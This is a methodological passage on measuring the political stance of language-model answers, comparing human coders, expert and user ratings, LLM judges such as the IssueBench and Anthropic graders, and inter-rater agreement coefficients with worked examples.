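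Coders' own politics may also cause errors. *Ideological asymmetries in online hostility, intimidation, obscenity, and prejudice* includes a check on the eight research assistants who coded tweets and reported their politics, on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Their ideology had no detectable relation to whether they labelled a tweet hateful (a correlation of 0.009), but the more liberal assistants were somewhat more likely to find stereotypes (a correlation of −0.136, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the codes). The check could easily have missed a larger effect, though, because the assistants averaged 2.46 on the scale, which left few conservatives to compare with the liberals.

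### Coders, experts and users answer different questions

Trained coders use written rules to decide what stance a text expresses. Some studies instead ask subject experts whether an answer is neutral by professional standards, or ask ordinary users how slanted it seems to them. Only the coders produce a stance score, though all three methods produce a number that looks like a measure of political bias.

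Goldfarb and colleagues ran the most detailed expert exercise of this kind on AI answers about news and politics. All of them are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds automated judges, so they have a stake in the outcome. They interviewed senior practitioners from fields such as intelligence, law and journalism, and turned the interviews into a flowchart that sorts the user's request by type and applies a standard for that type. If the user asks whether the state should do something, a neutral answer presents the competing views without steering the user toward one. If the request contains a false premise, a neutral answer corrects it without overcorrecting. If the user asks for an argument for one side, a neutral answer supplies it, and refusing counts as a failure of neutrality.

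Suppose a user asks for an essay in favour of abolishing the death penalty and gets a good one. A stance coder would be right to record "only for", and an expert who follows the flowchart would be right to record "neutral", because the model did what the user asked. If the user had instead asked whether the death penalty should be abolished and received the same essay, the stance code would be the same but the expert's verdict would change.

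Two experts independently applied the standards to about 160 answers that had not been used to develop the judge, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. On whether an answer was neutral, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 (another measure of agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect). They then sorted the roughly 100 answers that had failed the neutrality test into left, right, and none or other, with an alpha of 0.65, below the researchers' minimum of 0.67. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the third category, which makes agreement harder, and say they are still revising the protocol. With samples this small, the difference between passing and failing means little, because the 95% intervals for neutrality (0.60 to 0.83) and lean (0.51 to 0.78) both contain 0.67. But even with a detailed flowchart, the two experts disagreed quite often about which way an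 answer leaned.

The model judge that the team had calibrated to expert labels had an F1 (the F-score mentioned earlier, where 1 is perfect) of 0.86 on neutrality and 0.79 on lean. The lean figure weights each category by how often it occurs. It drops to 0.73 when the three categories count equally, so the judge did worse on less common labels. The judge's 0.79 and the experts' alpha of 0.65 don't show that the judge is more dependable than the experts. Alpha corrects for chance agreement and compares two people who worked alone, while F1 makes no such correction and compares the judge with labels that a senior expert had already revised. The results also don't show that expert guidance made the judge good at neutrality, because the team compared it with unguided models only on the quality of cited sources.

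Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (a co-author of the expert study) asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the political slant of answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The raters had no flowchart, and they compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them. They made 180,126 evaluations in total, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

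On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant and found it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats found it in those of seven. Since raters from opposite parties mostly agreed on the direction, hostility to the other side can't be the whole explanation. The size of the perceived slant does depend on the raters, so a panel with more Republicans would rate the same answers as more slanted. Stance coding is meant to remove this dependence, but in a study of perception it is part of the finding.

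One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. An Alibaba model argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and users saw its answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Users found answers given under this instruction less biased and better, and the Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived slant fell especially sharply among Republicans.

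The neutral answers also contained more words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides". A coder who follows a codebook would disregard such words and look at the arguments, but a user might respond to the tone alone. The neutrality instruction changed tone and content together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed to the improvement. Hall also concedes that an accurate answer can seem slanted and a wrong one can seem neutral.

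A newer experiment measured how users' ratings vary with their own positions. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans each considered four of 20 issues, such as abortion or gun control. For each issue, they stated their own position and then rated an answer to a question about it, again without knowing which model wrote it. Some answers argued for one side, and others gave each side a short paragraph. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was about 0.75 for answers that argued for the rater's own side, just under 0.7 for balanced answers, and below 0.5 for answers that argued for the other side.

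Participants hardly distinguished approval from perceived bias, although the two are different. They also rated whether the answer was biased, whether it was fair and whether it included their view, and all of these ratings rose and fell together. They found answers that argued only for their own side about as fair as answers that gave both sides; on average, agreement that the answer was fair was at most 2% lower for the balanced answers. A competent stance coder would not confuse a one-sided answer with a balanced one.

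Some readers also disapproved of balanced answers merely because they included the opposing side. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that argued their side. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because there "are not two sides of this coin". Stray and colleagues treat such reactions as data rather than rater error, because they define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both camps while keeping the two levels close. If the same ratings were used as a stance score, they would reflect the reader's beliefs as well as the answer's content.

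### Should coders' disagreements be resolved?

Researchers usually settle on one label per answer, as IssueBench did, and they have good reasons to. Many disagreements between coders are simple mistakes, such as missing a "not" in the last sentence, and aren't worth preserving. Others come from gaps in the codebook, which researchers have to find and close to reach a decision. Researchers also need a reference label if they want to check a model judge. And if the question is what an answer expresses under the rules, it seems incomplete to report that one coder chose "for" and the other "neutral".

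The case for keeping coders' disagreements is that some texts support two readings, and a single label hides this. Suppose ten coders read 100 hedged answers about abolishing the death penalty, and for every answer six choose "mostly for" and four choose neutral. After a majority vote, the dataset shows 100 answers in favour of abolition, just as it would if all ten coders had agreed every time. If the individual codes are kept, a researcher can also report that 40% of readings found no side taken, which describes how the model writes and is arguably the most interesting finding in the data.

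When coders disagree about a text, dropping it is worse than deciding its label by vote. Mohammad and colleagues collected at least eight readings per tweet and dropped the tweets on which fewer than 60% of readers agreed. This gave their contest clean data but made the task look easier than it is. In a study of language models, the same filter would remove mainly hedged answers, making the models look more outspoken than they are.

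Goldfarb and colleagues take a position between the two. They accept that reasonable experts can disagree deeply, which they call "reasonable pluralism", and they send such cases to a larger group that decides by majority vote if it can't agree. They list forcing a single label among the study's limitations, because it "collapses ambiguity that may itself be substantively meaningful", and they plan to mark ambiguous cases as ambiguous in future. That would also allow a fairer test of a model judge, which can currently lose marks for choosing a label that one of the two experts also chose.

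How to treat disagreement depends largely on its cause. Burnham's coders differed more often over documents that did not name Trump, so their disagreement reflected something about the texts. If coders differ because one of them recognized the model or dislikes its conclusion, as the Austrian experiment suggests they might, the disagreement reflects the coders and does not belong in the model's score. When users rate slant, the difference between Republican and Democratic ratings is itself the result, and a committee that adjudicated them into a single rating would remove it.

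For stance coding, it is probably sensible for coders to recheck each disputed answer against the codebook, correct any mistakes, and keep both codes where the rules allow either reading. A study can still publish a single label for each answer, as long as it also publishes the codes from before the discussion. It also helps to record the coders' politics, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a six-to-four split came from the answer or from the coders.

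## Language models as judges of free-text answers

For IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues gathered 25.8 million texts from ten models. One person working full-time would need more than 200 years to code them all at one text a minute. The researchers instead had a model judge label the texts, and used human coders only to choose and test the judge. The version published in April 2026 includes the judge's full instructions and counts its errors for each label.

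### What the judge sees and returns

The IssueBench instructions begin with the text to be labelled, followed by a note that a language model wrote it when asked about a particular issue. The judge then chooses a label from 1 ("only for") to 5 ("only against"), or "refusal". A program inserts the issue in several wordings. For capitalism, the two sides are "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". The instructions need to name both sides because "capitalism" alone is not a proposition, and a judge that read the scale backwards would reverse every score.

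The judge's input also shows whether the request was slanted, for example toward capitalism being good. The judge needs the request to recognize a refusal, but a request for praise may bias it toward finding praise in the text. To prevent this, the instructions tell the judge to rely only on the text and the rules. *Whose Side Are You On?* gives the judge a politician's post together with the tested model's reply. Its instructions also tell the judge not to decide by the topic alone or by whether the post is true.

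The four IssueBench labels for texts that take a side specify how much of the argument supports that side, 100% for "only" and about 90% for "mostly". Any mention of an opposing view rules out "only", and the example of "mostly" is a text that argues one side throughout and ends with a brief mention of the other. "Neutral" and "refusal" have no percentage. "Neutral" covers both plain description and rough balance, and any clear tendency rules it out. A text that gives 75% of its argument to one side therefore fits neither "mostly" nor "neutral", a gap that Chalkidis's lower threshold closes.

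The printed instructions also mistakenly call the example of a "mostly against" text a core example of "2", the label for "mostly for". This seems to have had little effect. In the first test the judge labelled none of the 56 "mostly against" texts "mostly for", and in a later test it did so for three of 170.

Studies differ in whether and when the judge must explain its label. A language model writes from beginning to end, so an explanation can affect the label only if it comes first. The IssueBench judge returns only a label. The judge in *Whose Side Are You On?* returns its label and then a one-sentence reason, which may help a researcher spot errors but can't prevent them. The grader in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) must list the problems it finds before giving a score. None of the three studies reports how the order affects accuracy.

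### Scores from probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one) before it writes one. Most studies ignore these probabilities and record whichever label the judge writes. Röttger and colleagues ran their judge at a temperature of 1, so it drew each label at random in proportion to its probability. A judge that gave "only for" 60% and "mostly for" 40% would return "only for" in about six runs out of ten. This randomness largely averages out over thousands of texts, but it makes any single label less reliable.

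Numerical scales have a further problem. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) had several models score the same texts from 1 to 9. The scores heaped on certain numbers, did not follow the distribution of the reference scores, and differed from one model to the next. The remedy is to use the probabilities of all nine scores:

Score = 1 × *p*(1) + 2 × *p*(2) + … + 9 × *p*(9)

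Here *p*(*k*) is the probability the judge assigns to score *k*, rescaled so that the nine probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the judge assigns the invented answer about the death penalty a 60% probability of scoring 6, 30% of scoring 7 and 10% of scoring 8. The written score would usually be 6, but the weighted score is 6.5. If the judge instead put 95% on 6 and 5% on 5, the written score would still usually be 6, but the weighted score would be 5.95.

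Some researchers show the judge two texts at a time and ask which is further along the scale, instead of asking for a score. Enough comparisons produce a ranking. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* found that direct scoring could match or beat this method, but only after the probability weighting. Its test data came from social science research on a range of subjects, so the result is only indirect evidence about scoring the stance of AI answers.

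Weighting also has drawbacks. A judge that splits its probability equally between 1 and 9 produces a weighted score of 5, the same as a judge that puts all its probability on 5, the neutral score. Refusals contain no number, so they need separate treatment. Some providers do not disclose the probabilities, which limits the choice of judge.

### Combining judges in a panel

A judge panel combines several judges' labels into one, usually by taking the median, as in *Framing the Narrative*, or the mean. Suppose three judges give an answer 4, 4 and 1 on a five-point scale. The median is 4, while the mean is 3, the neutral point, which no judge chose. The median is therefore safer when one judge misreads the answer, though it hides the judges' disagreement.

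Neither method can correct a mistake that all the judges make. Judges from different developers may be less likely to share a mistake or a political skew. A median requires ordered labels, so if one judge returns "refusal" and two return numbers, the researchers need a separate rule, such as a majority vote on whether the answer is a refusal.

### How IssueBench chose its judge

Two IssueBench authors hand-coded the 500 texts mentioned earlier, all from a pilot study. They disagreed on only 2.8% of the texts, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97. Röttger and colleagues credit the clarity of the guidelines, which the authors had developed together beforehand. The researchers then tried 13 language models as judges, each with eight versions of the instructions of up to 380 words, and compared all 104 combinations with the human labels.

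They ranked the combinations by macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's uses of the label that match the human coders, and recall is the share of the human coders' uses that the judge finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A judge can't score well by getting only the common labels right.

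The best judge was Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with downloadable weights, which scored 0.77. The table gives its results on the 500 pilot texts, and the last column gives the F1 from a later check on 900 texts.

| Label | Human-labelled texts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only for | 137 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Mostly for | 63 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
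| Neutral | 93 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Mostly against | 56 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Only against | 91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Refusal | 60 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Merging the "only" and "mostly" labels on each side raises macro-F1 to 0.88. The judge made 113 errors on the 500 texts, and only three of them assigned a text to the opposite side. In 58 cases it confused "only" with "mostly", slightly more than the 50 in which it differed from the human coders on whether the text took a side. In 39 of those 50, the judge assigned a side to a text that the humans had labelled neutral. The remaining two errors were missed refusals. F1 for neutral texts stays at 0.68 after the merge.

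The wording of the instructions mattered about as much as the choice among good models. Llama's macro-F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.77 across the eight versions of the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4, one of four newer models tested later, ranged from 0.61 to 0.79. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score in that later test, 0.82. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, did poorly however the instructions were worded, never scoring above 0.44.

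Picking the best of 104 combinations tends to overstate how well the winner performs, because some of its success on the 500 texts will be luck. In a later check, the lead author labelled 900 new texts, 90 from each tested model. The judge scored 0.78 on them, so luck seems to have played little part. The judge also no longer tended to see a side in neutral texts, making 34 errors in each direction. However, one person's labels are a weaker standard than two people's, especially when that person led the design of the study.

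The judge overused "mostly for" in both tests, choosing it 99 times in the first, against 63 for the human coders, and 207 times in the second, against 167. IssueBench reports that on 77 of its 212 issues, GPT-4o mini produced hedged support ("mostly for") in at least half of its texts when asked to write in favour. Because the judge overuses this label, the count of 77 is probably somewhat too high.

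### A newer judge for the Swedish election

Bruinsma and colleagues reused the six labels in their study of the 2026 Swedish election. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 146,350 Swedish texts from six models. The researchers converted the five stance labels into scores from +2 ("only for") to −2 ("only against") and averaged them for each proposition, leaving out refusals.

Of Grok's 74 texts on introducing a third legal gender, the judge labelled 11 "only for", 1 "mostly for", 25 neutral, 17 "mostly against" and 20 "only against", which gives an average of −0.46. If the judge had mistakenly labelled ten "mostly against" texts "only against", the correct average would be −0.32. The average would still be negative despite the errors, so the direction of such a score is more reliable than its size.

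Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.82 on English texts from older models, so the figure may not hold for Swedish texts from newer ones. Bruinsma and colleagues have set aside 540 texts for two human coders, but the coding was not complete when they published in September 2026. The study also limited the tested models to 1,024 tokens per text and kept texts that ended at the limit. A judge reading an essay that breaks off before the counterarguments could reasonably label it "only for", although the full essay would have been "mostly for".

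### Multiple choice, replies and quotations

Researchers can also compare a judge's labels with the stance the tested model selects in multiple-choice questions. *Whose Side Are You On?* does this with 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries. The tested model answers five multiple-choice questions about whether it is aligned with the post, favours it, finds it compatible with its usual responses, agrees with it or supports it. In response to two further prompts, it writes a reply to the politician and a comment to publish while quoting the post. The judge, Google's Gemma-3-27B, labels each of these texts as support, opposition, neutral or not sure.

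The study accepts a multiple-choice stance only if at least four of the five answers match and none takes the opposite side. It then compares that stance with the labels for the two texts. It discards the post if the three methods produce both support and opposition, or if no two of them give the same result.

Gemma-3-12B's settled multiple-choice stance matched its replies on 59.8% of posts and its quotation comments on 55.4%. All three methods matched on 48.9%. The paper also reports 75.8% agreement between multiple choice and quotations, which contradicts the 55.4%. The 75.8% almost certainly refers to replies and quotations. If so, the two kinds of free text agree with each other far more than either agrees with multiple choice. Some of that agreement may come from the judge, which labels both texts and could misread them in the same way.

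The prompts explain part of the gap. Multiple choice offers "neutral" as an option, whereas both free-text prompts instruct the model to express a clear opinion and not to refuse merely because a post is political. A model with no strong view could therefore choose "neutral" in multiple choice and then write two mildly supportive texts because the prompt required an opinion. Under the study's rule, two matching labels are enough, so this post would presumably count as supported. The study found that few neutral stances survived the comparison, but one would expect that result from these prompts whether or not the models held firm views.

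The annotators who reviewed 30 disputed posts also found nine answers that cited a lack of information and ten that missed the post's main point. In seven of their 90 assessments, the model judged a person, country or organisation instead of the policy or action. For example, one post praised the results of Ukrainian drone strikes and called for more technology at the front. The model's comment urged continued support for Ukraine, which is a stance on the country more than on the post's proposal.

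The study concludes that wrong labels from the judge explain little of the disagreement, because the annotators found only three among the 60 texts from disputed posts, or 5%. That conclusion looks doubtful. When annotators checked the judge on randomly chosen posts, it had mislabelled four of 35 replies and seven of 35 quotation comments, or 16% overall. A wrong label tends to create a disagreement, so errors should be more common among the disputed posts. The random check covered seven models and the samples are small, which may explain the difference, but 5% could also be too low.

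One of the judge's errors involved an ambiguous reply. A post promised "A Britain that is better off" under Labour, and the tested model replied that this was a bold promise and that voters would want to hear the specifics. A reader could take that as polite interest or polite doubt, and the annotators rejected the judge's label.

### Graders that score political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic also use language models to grade political answers. Their graders measure bias, as each company defines it, rather than stance toward a proposition.

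OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5, grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view on political grounds
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the user's request justifies
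- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The grader scores each fault and then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 0 is best. The overall score doesn't show which side an answer takes, so an answer that argues for abolishing the death penalty as the model's own opinion could get the same 0.4 as one that argues for keeping it. Refusals and one-sided opinions also both raise the overall score, although a stance coder would put them in different categories.

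While refining the grader's instructions, OpenAI checked it against reference answers written to illustrate the company's standard of objectivity. Even these answers score above zero, which OpenAI attributes to a strict rubric, so a small positive score doesn't prove bias. The highest average score among the models OpenAI tested was 0.138, for o3. OpenAI's post doesn't report how often the grader agreed with human raters.

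Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers to paired requests from opposing political perspectives. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, and the tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on three measures, using the method explained in the accompanying documentation, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*.

To score even-handedness, the grader sees both answers and chooses between A (the first is better), B (the second is better) and C (they are similarly helpful). It judges arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, and stories on originality and execution. Anthropic records the probability of C and counts the pair as even-handed if that probability exceeds 0.5. Two equally persuasive essays, one for abolishing the death penalty and one for keeping it, should therefore pass. A stance coder would label each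 essay "only for" its own side, which would not show whether the essays were equally good.

The other two measures score each answer separately. The grader uses one scale from 1 to 5 for how far hedges and opposing arguments dominate the answer, and another for how far the model avoids the task. For each scale, Anthropic adds the grader's probabilities for 4 and 5, averages the results for the two answers in a pair, and applies the same threshold of 0.5. The company still tests even-handedness before each launch. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

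Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 pairs of answers per model. GPT-5 had to write its choice because OpenAI does not reveal the model's token probabilities. Anthropic lowered the threshold for Claude's grades on opposing perspectives from 0.5 to 0.1 for this comparison, to match GPT-5's grades as closely as possible. If Claude gave an answer a 15% chance of heavy hedging, that answer would count as hedged in this comparison but not in Anthropic's main results. The share of answers that acknowledge the other side therefore depends on a threshold that the rubric does not specify.

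On even-handedness, the two graders gave the same verdict 92% of the time. This figure overstates how well they agree, because most pairs passed. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time, and Anthropic's own chance-corrected figure is a moderate 0.55 on Cohen's kappa. Anthropic notes that human graders agreed on only 85% of pairs in a similar exercise. Models may apply a rubric more consistently than people do, but that doesn't determine how the rubric should be interpreted.

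The graders disagreed most on Meta's Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, staff who read the disputed pairs found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do the task. Such an answer might say only that the issue is complex and that people see it differently. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude gave both kinds of pair a failing grade.

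Claude's verdicts seem closer to Anthropic's description of even-handedness, in which both answers should have similar depth and evidence. But the option both graders had to accept or reject was "similarly helpful", and a grader that gives weight to neutral information could rate a courteous overview as helpful. The wording also doesn't specify how to grade a model that politely evades both requests. The two answers are then similarly unhelpful, so a grader could pick C every time, and a model that never did the task would look perfectly even-handed on this measure. The model's score for avoiding the task should reveal this, provided the grader treats a polite overview as avoidance. Requiring an answer to do the task before it can count as helpful would remove much of this ambiguity, and researchers could then check whether the two graders still disagreed.

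## Measuring agreement between raters

The agreement figures quoted so far come from several coefficients, and the same labels can score high on one and low on another. To interpret a figure such as 0.84, a reader needs to know which coefficient it is, who the raters were and which answers they rated. All of these coefficients measure reliability, and they provide evidence about validity only if the raters include people whose readings the researcher has good reason to trust.

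### Five coefficients from one table

Suppose two raters, A and B, label the same 100 answers about abolishing the death penalty. The counts are invented.

| | B: against | B: neutral | B: for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: against** | 30 | 8 | 0 | 38 |
| **A: neutral** | 4 | 20 | 6 | 30 |
| **A: for** | 0 | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| **Total** | 34 | 32 | 34 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which both raters give the same label, here (30 + 20 + 28) / 100 = 78%. It does not correct for agreement that would occur by chance. It also counts all disagreements equally, whether the two labels are "for" and "against" or "for" and "neutral".

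Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for luck. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Rater A labels 38% of the answers "against" and rater B labels 34% "against", so by chance they would both choose "against" on 0.38 × 0.34 = 12.9% of answers. Adding 9.6% for "neutral" and 10.9% for "for" gives a *P*ₑ of 33.4%. Kappa is then (0.78 − 0.334) / (1 − 0.334) = 0.67, so the raters achieved about two-thirds of the agreement available beyond chance. Kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious.

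Quadratic-weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. Score the three labels −1, 0 and +1, and let *D*ₒ be the average squared difference between the two raters' scores and *D*ₑ the average squared difference under random labelling. Then

Weighted κ = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

In the table, the raters' labels differ by one step on 22 answers and by two steps on none, so *D*ₒ is 0.22. Under random labelling, they would differ by one step on 42.8% of answers and by two steps on 23.8%. A two-step difference counts four times as much, so *D*ₑ is 0.428 + 4 × 0.238 = 1.38, and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.22 / 1.38 = 0.84.

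Weighting raises the agreement score from 0.67 to 0.84 on the same ratings because the raters never confused "for" with "against", and small disagreements now count for little. This is reasonable if direction is what matters. But all 22 disagreements are about whether an answer takes a side. Of the 42 answers that at least one rater called neutral, both called only 20 neutral. The 0.84 is therefore of little use in a study of how often a model stays neutral. Squaring the differences also assumes that the labels are equally spaced.

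Krippendorff's alpha (α) has the same form, 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ, but it calculates chance disagreement from all the raters' labels pooled together. It works with any number of raters, even if some skipped some answers. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between labels. Alpha for the invented table is 0.67 if every disagreement counts the same and 0.84 with squared distances, so an alpha is hard to interpret without its distance measure. Alpha also doesn't show whether disagreement comes from scattered mistakes or from one rater who is consistently stricter than the others.

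Pearson's correlation (*r*) measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If *a* and *b* are the two raters' scores for an answer, and *ā* and *b̄* are their averages, then

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*b* − *b̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*b* − *b̄*)²]

For the invented table, *r* is also 0.84. It nearly equals weighted kappa because A and B have almost the same average and spread. When their averages or spreads differ, the two coefficients diverge, because correlation ignores those differences.

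### When nearly every answer has the same label

Kappa can be close to zero even when raters almost always agree. Suppose A and B label another 100 answers, this time with only two labels.

| | B: against | B: for |
|---|---|---|
| **A: against** | 0 | 3 |
| **A: for** | 3 | 94 |

Two raters agree on 94% of the answers. But each uses "for" 97% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.97² + 0.03² = 94.18%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) = −0.03, which is slightly worse than chance.

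The low kappa reflects a real gap in the evidence: the raters never agreed on an answer against abolition, so they have not shown they can recognize one. Yet both would report that 97% of the answers support abolition, because their disagreements cancel out in the total. The low kappa here therefore means that the sample contained too few "against" answers to test the raters, not that they were careless. Alpha has the same problem and is also −0.03 here. Publishing the full table of labels shows the cause, and adding more answers with the rare label tests whether the raters can recognize them.

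High agreement with a low kappa is common in stance research because models often give the same kind of answer nearly every time. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged replies that six AI systems gave to users with different political views. The judges first labelled each reply by whether it took a position of its own, declined to, or presented one side as plain fact. On whether Nazism was evil, they gave the same label to 98.0% of replies, but kappa was only 0.249. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 97%. On climate change, the judges agreed less often (88.6%), but kappa was much higher, at 0.649.

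Combining topics can hide differences in agreement between them. Across all 27,828 replies, the judges' kappa was 0.885, but the unweighted average of the six topics' kappas is 0.70. The overall figure is higher partly because refusals were common on some topics and rare on others, which makes the combined labels more varied and lowers the agreement expected by chance. A study that measures stance on one proposition should therefore report kappa for that proposition.

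### When one rater scores everything higher

Suppose rater A scores five answers 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 on a 0–10 scale, and rater B scores each answer two points higher, at 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10. The correlation is 1, although the raters never give the same score. Percent agreement is 0%, unweighted kappa is −0.09, and quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.70. If 5 is neutral, the model is slightly "against" by A's average of 4.8 and clearly "for" by B's average of 6.8.

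*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) used both correlation and kappa to test 54 language models as judges. The models and three expert annotators scored 1,994 answers for accuracy against a reference answer. Thirty-six models correlated with the human average at 0.80 or more, but only 27 of those also met the study's standard for kappa, which was based on how well the humans agreed with one another. Contested questions have no reference answer, so these pass rates are weak evidence of how well models score stance. But they do show that a study relying on correlation alone can accept judges that would fail a stricter test.

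The loaded-terms test in *Framing the Narrative* counted a reversal when a model's answers to the two wordings fell on opposite sides of the midpoint, in the direction the wording suggested. Of the three judges that scored free-text answers from the seven models with downloadable weights, Command A and Llama 4 Scout had the highest pairwise correlation, at 0.79. Yet the reversal rate was 7.8% when Command A alone scored the answers and 20.5% when Llama 4 Scout did. Two judges can rank answers in much the same order and still produce this gap if they draw the line between neutral and a side in different places.

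Correlation is still useful when raters work on different scales. Fu and colleagues had judges score political lean from −10 to +10 and volunteers score it from −3 to +3, so exact agreement would have been meaningless. But their correlation can't show whether the judges exaggerated how far the answers leaned.

### What recent validations compared

The table gathers the main checks from three studies published in 2026. All the coefficients concern free-text answers, but the raters and samples differ.

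| Study | Raters compared | Answers covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Mean of three judges and mean of three volunteers | 100, from the condition where judges agreed least | *r* = 0.626 |
| *Framing the Narrative* | Pairs of human annotators | 200, from models with downloadable weights | Average *r* = 0.77 |
| *Framing the Narrative* | Pairs of judges | The same 200 | Average *r* = 0.79 |
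| *Framing the Narrative* | Median of three humans and median of three judges | The same 200 | *r* = 0.85 |
| *Framing the Narrative* | Pairs of judges | About 6,900, from three closed commercial models | *r* = 0.44 to 0.62 |
| Timoneda | Two judges, on labels | 27,828, from all topics | κ = 0.885 |
| Timoneda | Two judges, on stance scores | 16,076 that both judges scored | *r* = 0.923 |
| Timoneda | Mean of two judges and the author | 145 pilot answers on abortion | *r* = 0.74, weighted κ = 0.71 |

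For the last row, Timoneda reports in the main text that a human coder annotated 700 classifications and that the correlation was 0.74, but not how many answers the correlation covers. According to an appendix, Timoneda was the coder, and the 700 answers came from a pilot on abortion with an earlier GPT model, not from the main study. The judges labelled 527 of these answers as refusals and disagreed about the label of 28 more, which left 145 with stance scores to compare.

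The author scored all 700 answers on the 0–10 scale but did not label refusals, so the check has no human labels to compare with those behind the kappa of 0.885. It supports those labels only indirectly, since the author gave 347 of the 555 excluded answers a 5 (the midpoint), 203 a 6, and five a 7.

### Agreement among judges can reflect shared errors

Without an outside reference, no coefficient can show whether raters who agree are reading answers correctly or misreading them in the same way. On Timoneda's 145 answers, GPT-5.5's scores averaged 0.68 points below the author's, and Claude Opus 4.8's averaged 0.40 points below. Timoneda explains that the judges' written rules placed "legal with limits" answers lower on the scale than the author had. Comparing only the two judges would not have revealed this difference, whichever reading is better.

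One-word replies caused a more obvious error. Timoneda's judges saw only the reply, not the question or the rest of the conversation. When a system answered "Yes" to whether Nazism was evil, one judge often scored the reply 5 and the other 0, on a scale where 10 is the strongest condemnation. Both scores were far too low, since the reply deserved a 10 in context. The error was noticeable because the scores differed, but if both judges had chosen 5, they would have agreed perfectly. Timoneda corrected such replies with a fixed rule. Adding a judge from a third developer would not have helped, because it would not have seen the question either.

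The 200 answers in *Framing the Narrative* allow a rough test for shared errors. Averaging three raters' scores cancels some of their individual errors. If each pair of raters correlates at *r*, the average has a reliability of 3*r* / (1 + 2*r*), which is 0.91 for the humans and 0.92 for the judges. If both groups were measuring the same thing and all six raters made independent errors, the two averages should correlate at about √(0.91 × 0.92) = 0.91. The study used medians, which usually cancel slightly less error, so 0.9 is a fair benchmark. The observed correlation was 0.85. Shared errors within either group could explain the shortfall, but chance could too, because there were only 200 answers.

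This calculation also shows why the 0.85 doesn't mean the judges agreed with people better than people agreed with each other. The 0.77 measures agreement between individual annotators, while the 0.85 measures agreement between medians of three, which contain less individual error. A fairer comparison would measure how well one judge and one human each agree with the same group of other humans.

One of the three annotators also used the middle of the scale more than the other two. The researchers suggest that this person may have chosen neutral whenever an answer hedged or declined to take a clear position. That habit lowers the average human correlation, but taking the median largely removes its effect on the reference score. If the annotator was right about some of the hedged answers, though, taking the median discarded the better score. The judges' good match with the human median would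 then partly reflect a mistake they shared with the other two annotators.

### The choice of answers changes the result

Fu and colleagues measured how far models shift when users disclose their political identity, state an opinion, or do both. The judges' rank correlations with one another were at least 0.91 on answers to users who did neither, but ranged from 0.38 to 0.76 for the shift caused by identity and opinion together. The researchers deliberately made their human check hard by drawing all 100 answers from the condition in which users did both.

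Agreement drops partly because a shift is one score minus another, so it contains the errors of both scores, while much of the real variation they share cancels out. The human check used the scores, not the shifts, so these answers may be easier to score than the range of 0.38 to 0.76 suggests. The researchers also don't report how well the three volunteers agreed with one another, so the correlation of 0.626 could mean that the judges often missed stances that the volunteers recognized, or that the volunteers disagreed about what the answers expressed.

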